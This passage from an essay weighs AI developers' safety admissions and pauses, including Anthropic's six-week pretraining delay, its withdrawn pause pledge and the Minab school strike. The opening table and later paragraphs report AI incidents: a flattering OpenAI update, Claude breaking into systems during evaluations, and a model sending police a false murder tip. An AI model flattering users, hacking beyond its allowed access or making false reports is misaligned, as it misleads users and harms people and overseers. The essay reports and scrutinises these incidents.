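| OpenAI's flattering update | Users | 7 days | The update |
| Claude's January break-in | Anthropic, preparing records for METR | About 8 months | Nothing further; it had already paused some tests and training |
| The attack during the British test | The AI Security Institute | At most 5 weeks | Routine internet access in its cybersecurity tests |
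| The false police tip | Anthropic | 81 days until it told the police | Live web access in internal evaluations |

Outsiders learned of faults within weeks when someone outside Anthropic had found them, but it took months for them to learn of the two that Anthropic found itself. Part of that longer delay was the time Anthropic took to notice the faults, which is not concealment. But the police could not have complained about a tip they did not know was false, so they depended entirely on Anthropic to look for the error and tell them.

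### The six-week delay

The largest sacrifice any of these companies claims to have made is a delay in training a model. On 30 November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of text and other data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had decided the next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection against theft than the company could yet provide.

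He also announced, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Customers kept the models they already had, the newest of which had come out on 9 November, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

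After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants a law that would make all companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. The delay is meant to prevent the runaway self-improvement that worried the employees who signed the July statement.

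Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, which disagrees. It estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this is probably a slight underestimate.

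A six-week delay can shrink to three days because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. If a car maker postpones its next model by six weeks while its engineers keep improving the engine, the car comes out with a better engine than it would have had on schedule, and the company's engineering has hardly fallen behind. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. He and Lifland may both be right, because he is talking about the next model and Lifland is talking about when AI becomes dangerous.

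By Lifland's estimates, the 14-day wait would matter more, although it sounds smaller. If Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI research was being automated, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would come about four weeks later. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the white-collar AI by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain. The AI Futures Project also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, which gives it some reason to find six weeks unimpressive, though it calls the essay a step in the right direction.

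The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If a hundred extra people make the next model much harder to steal, the six weeks could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. But according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

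Outsiders cannot easily check that the delay is real. A reader called Archimedes, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), asked whether Anthropic might just have reached a natural gap between training runs. Another reader replied that somebody inside would expose the pause if it were a cover for racing ahead. That is plausible, but employees do not always speak up. Evaluators embedded in the company would be a better check if they could see its training schedule.

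Amodei was less forthcoming about the past. He wrote that Anthropic had "made many mistakes" but did not say what they were, and he wrote that its record nevertheless "validates the overall strategy". This is close to Niebuhr's point that people judge their sins but do not judge themselves as sinners.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026, nine months before the delay, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise to do something similar. Under the policy, first published in 2023, it had promised to pause training more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Time reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

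Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors went ahead. Anthropic argued that the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace. It had also struggled to establish whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. It had hoped that governments would turn such rules into law, but this had mostly not happened.

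Critics called this a retreat. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, thought the companies had helped create the race they now gave as their excuse. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes him arguing that if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law, "the race dynamic might not have escalated". Anthropic could answer that it supported some laws, though it also lobbied against others.

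In one sense, withdrawing the promise was an abatement. If Anthropic no longer believed it would stop while its rivals carried on, saying so was more honest than keeping the promise on its website. But the public lost something useful, because critics can no longer point to an unsafe model and say that Anthropic has broken its word. The new policy lets Anthropic decide for itself whether to delay.

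The November delay seems to contradict the February reasoning, since Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its competitors. RogerDearnaley, another of StanislavKrym's readers, thinks the two are consistent. On this view, a company that wants to be first because it is more careful should go no faster than it must. It can delay six weeks and still be first, but it can't stop indefinitely. This reading is reasonable, and it implies that the company's restraint depends heavily on the size of its lead.

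Amodei proposes a law that would let governments block the training or release of models when safeguards have not kept up with capabilities. His company no longer promises to hold back in those cases itself.

OpenAI made a similar proposal on the same day. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI gave up nothing by proposing the limits, because they would depend on an agreement that did not yet exist.

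### Whether confessing danger is a sales pitch

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes the cynical case that AI developers' warnings are also marketing. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay about the dangers of AI, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. The magazine calls the essay a "pitch deck" that also advertises Anthropic as the responsible choice, and argues that someone who believed those warnings would propose stronger remedies.

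The dates prove little, because investors do not usually decide to invest $30 billion in 17 days. But Anthropic's shares also rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it had raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. Investors clearly did not think caution would ruin the company. They may have been buying for another reason, since Nolan reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, the delay looked like a sacrifice but coincided with a large rise in the share price, so it is poor evidence of sincerity.

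Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Some of its admissions have been unwelcome. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, and they drew some of their best material from the company's own warnings.

An admission is good evidence of sincerity only if a company that merely wanted to look good would have been less likely to make it. Such a company would readily announce that its models may soon be too powerful to control, but it would be much less willing to admit that it had ignored its own testers or that one of its models had sent the police a false tip about a murder. Admitting the break-ins falls somewhere in between, because they show both that Anthropic was careless and that Claude is good at hacking.

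The same test applies to what companies give up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after the August pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic says it will extend the November delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it judges that progress itself. During the spring security drive, it gave each team strict criteria to meet before returning to normal work. It could publish similar criteria for pretraining and let an outsider confirm that it had met them.

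The best test of the sales-pitch theory would come if Anthropic missed its published criteria just as a rival released a better model and its own shares were falling. The theory would be much more plausible if Anthropic then decided that the criteria had been too strict, and harder to defend if it waited anyway. Another test is whether the hundred or so people it moved to safety work are still there in a year.

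### The school in Minab

A government has no shares to sell, so it has less to gain from a dramatic confession. It may also feel less pressure to make one. During the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

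The American forces were using the software company Palantir's targeting system, Maven, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The children's families cannot check this until the Pentagon publishes its findings.
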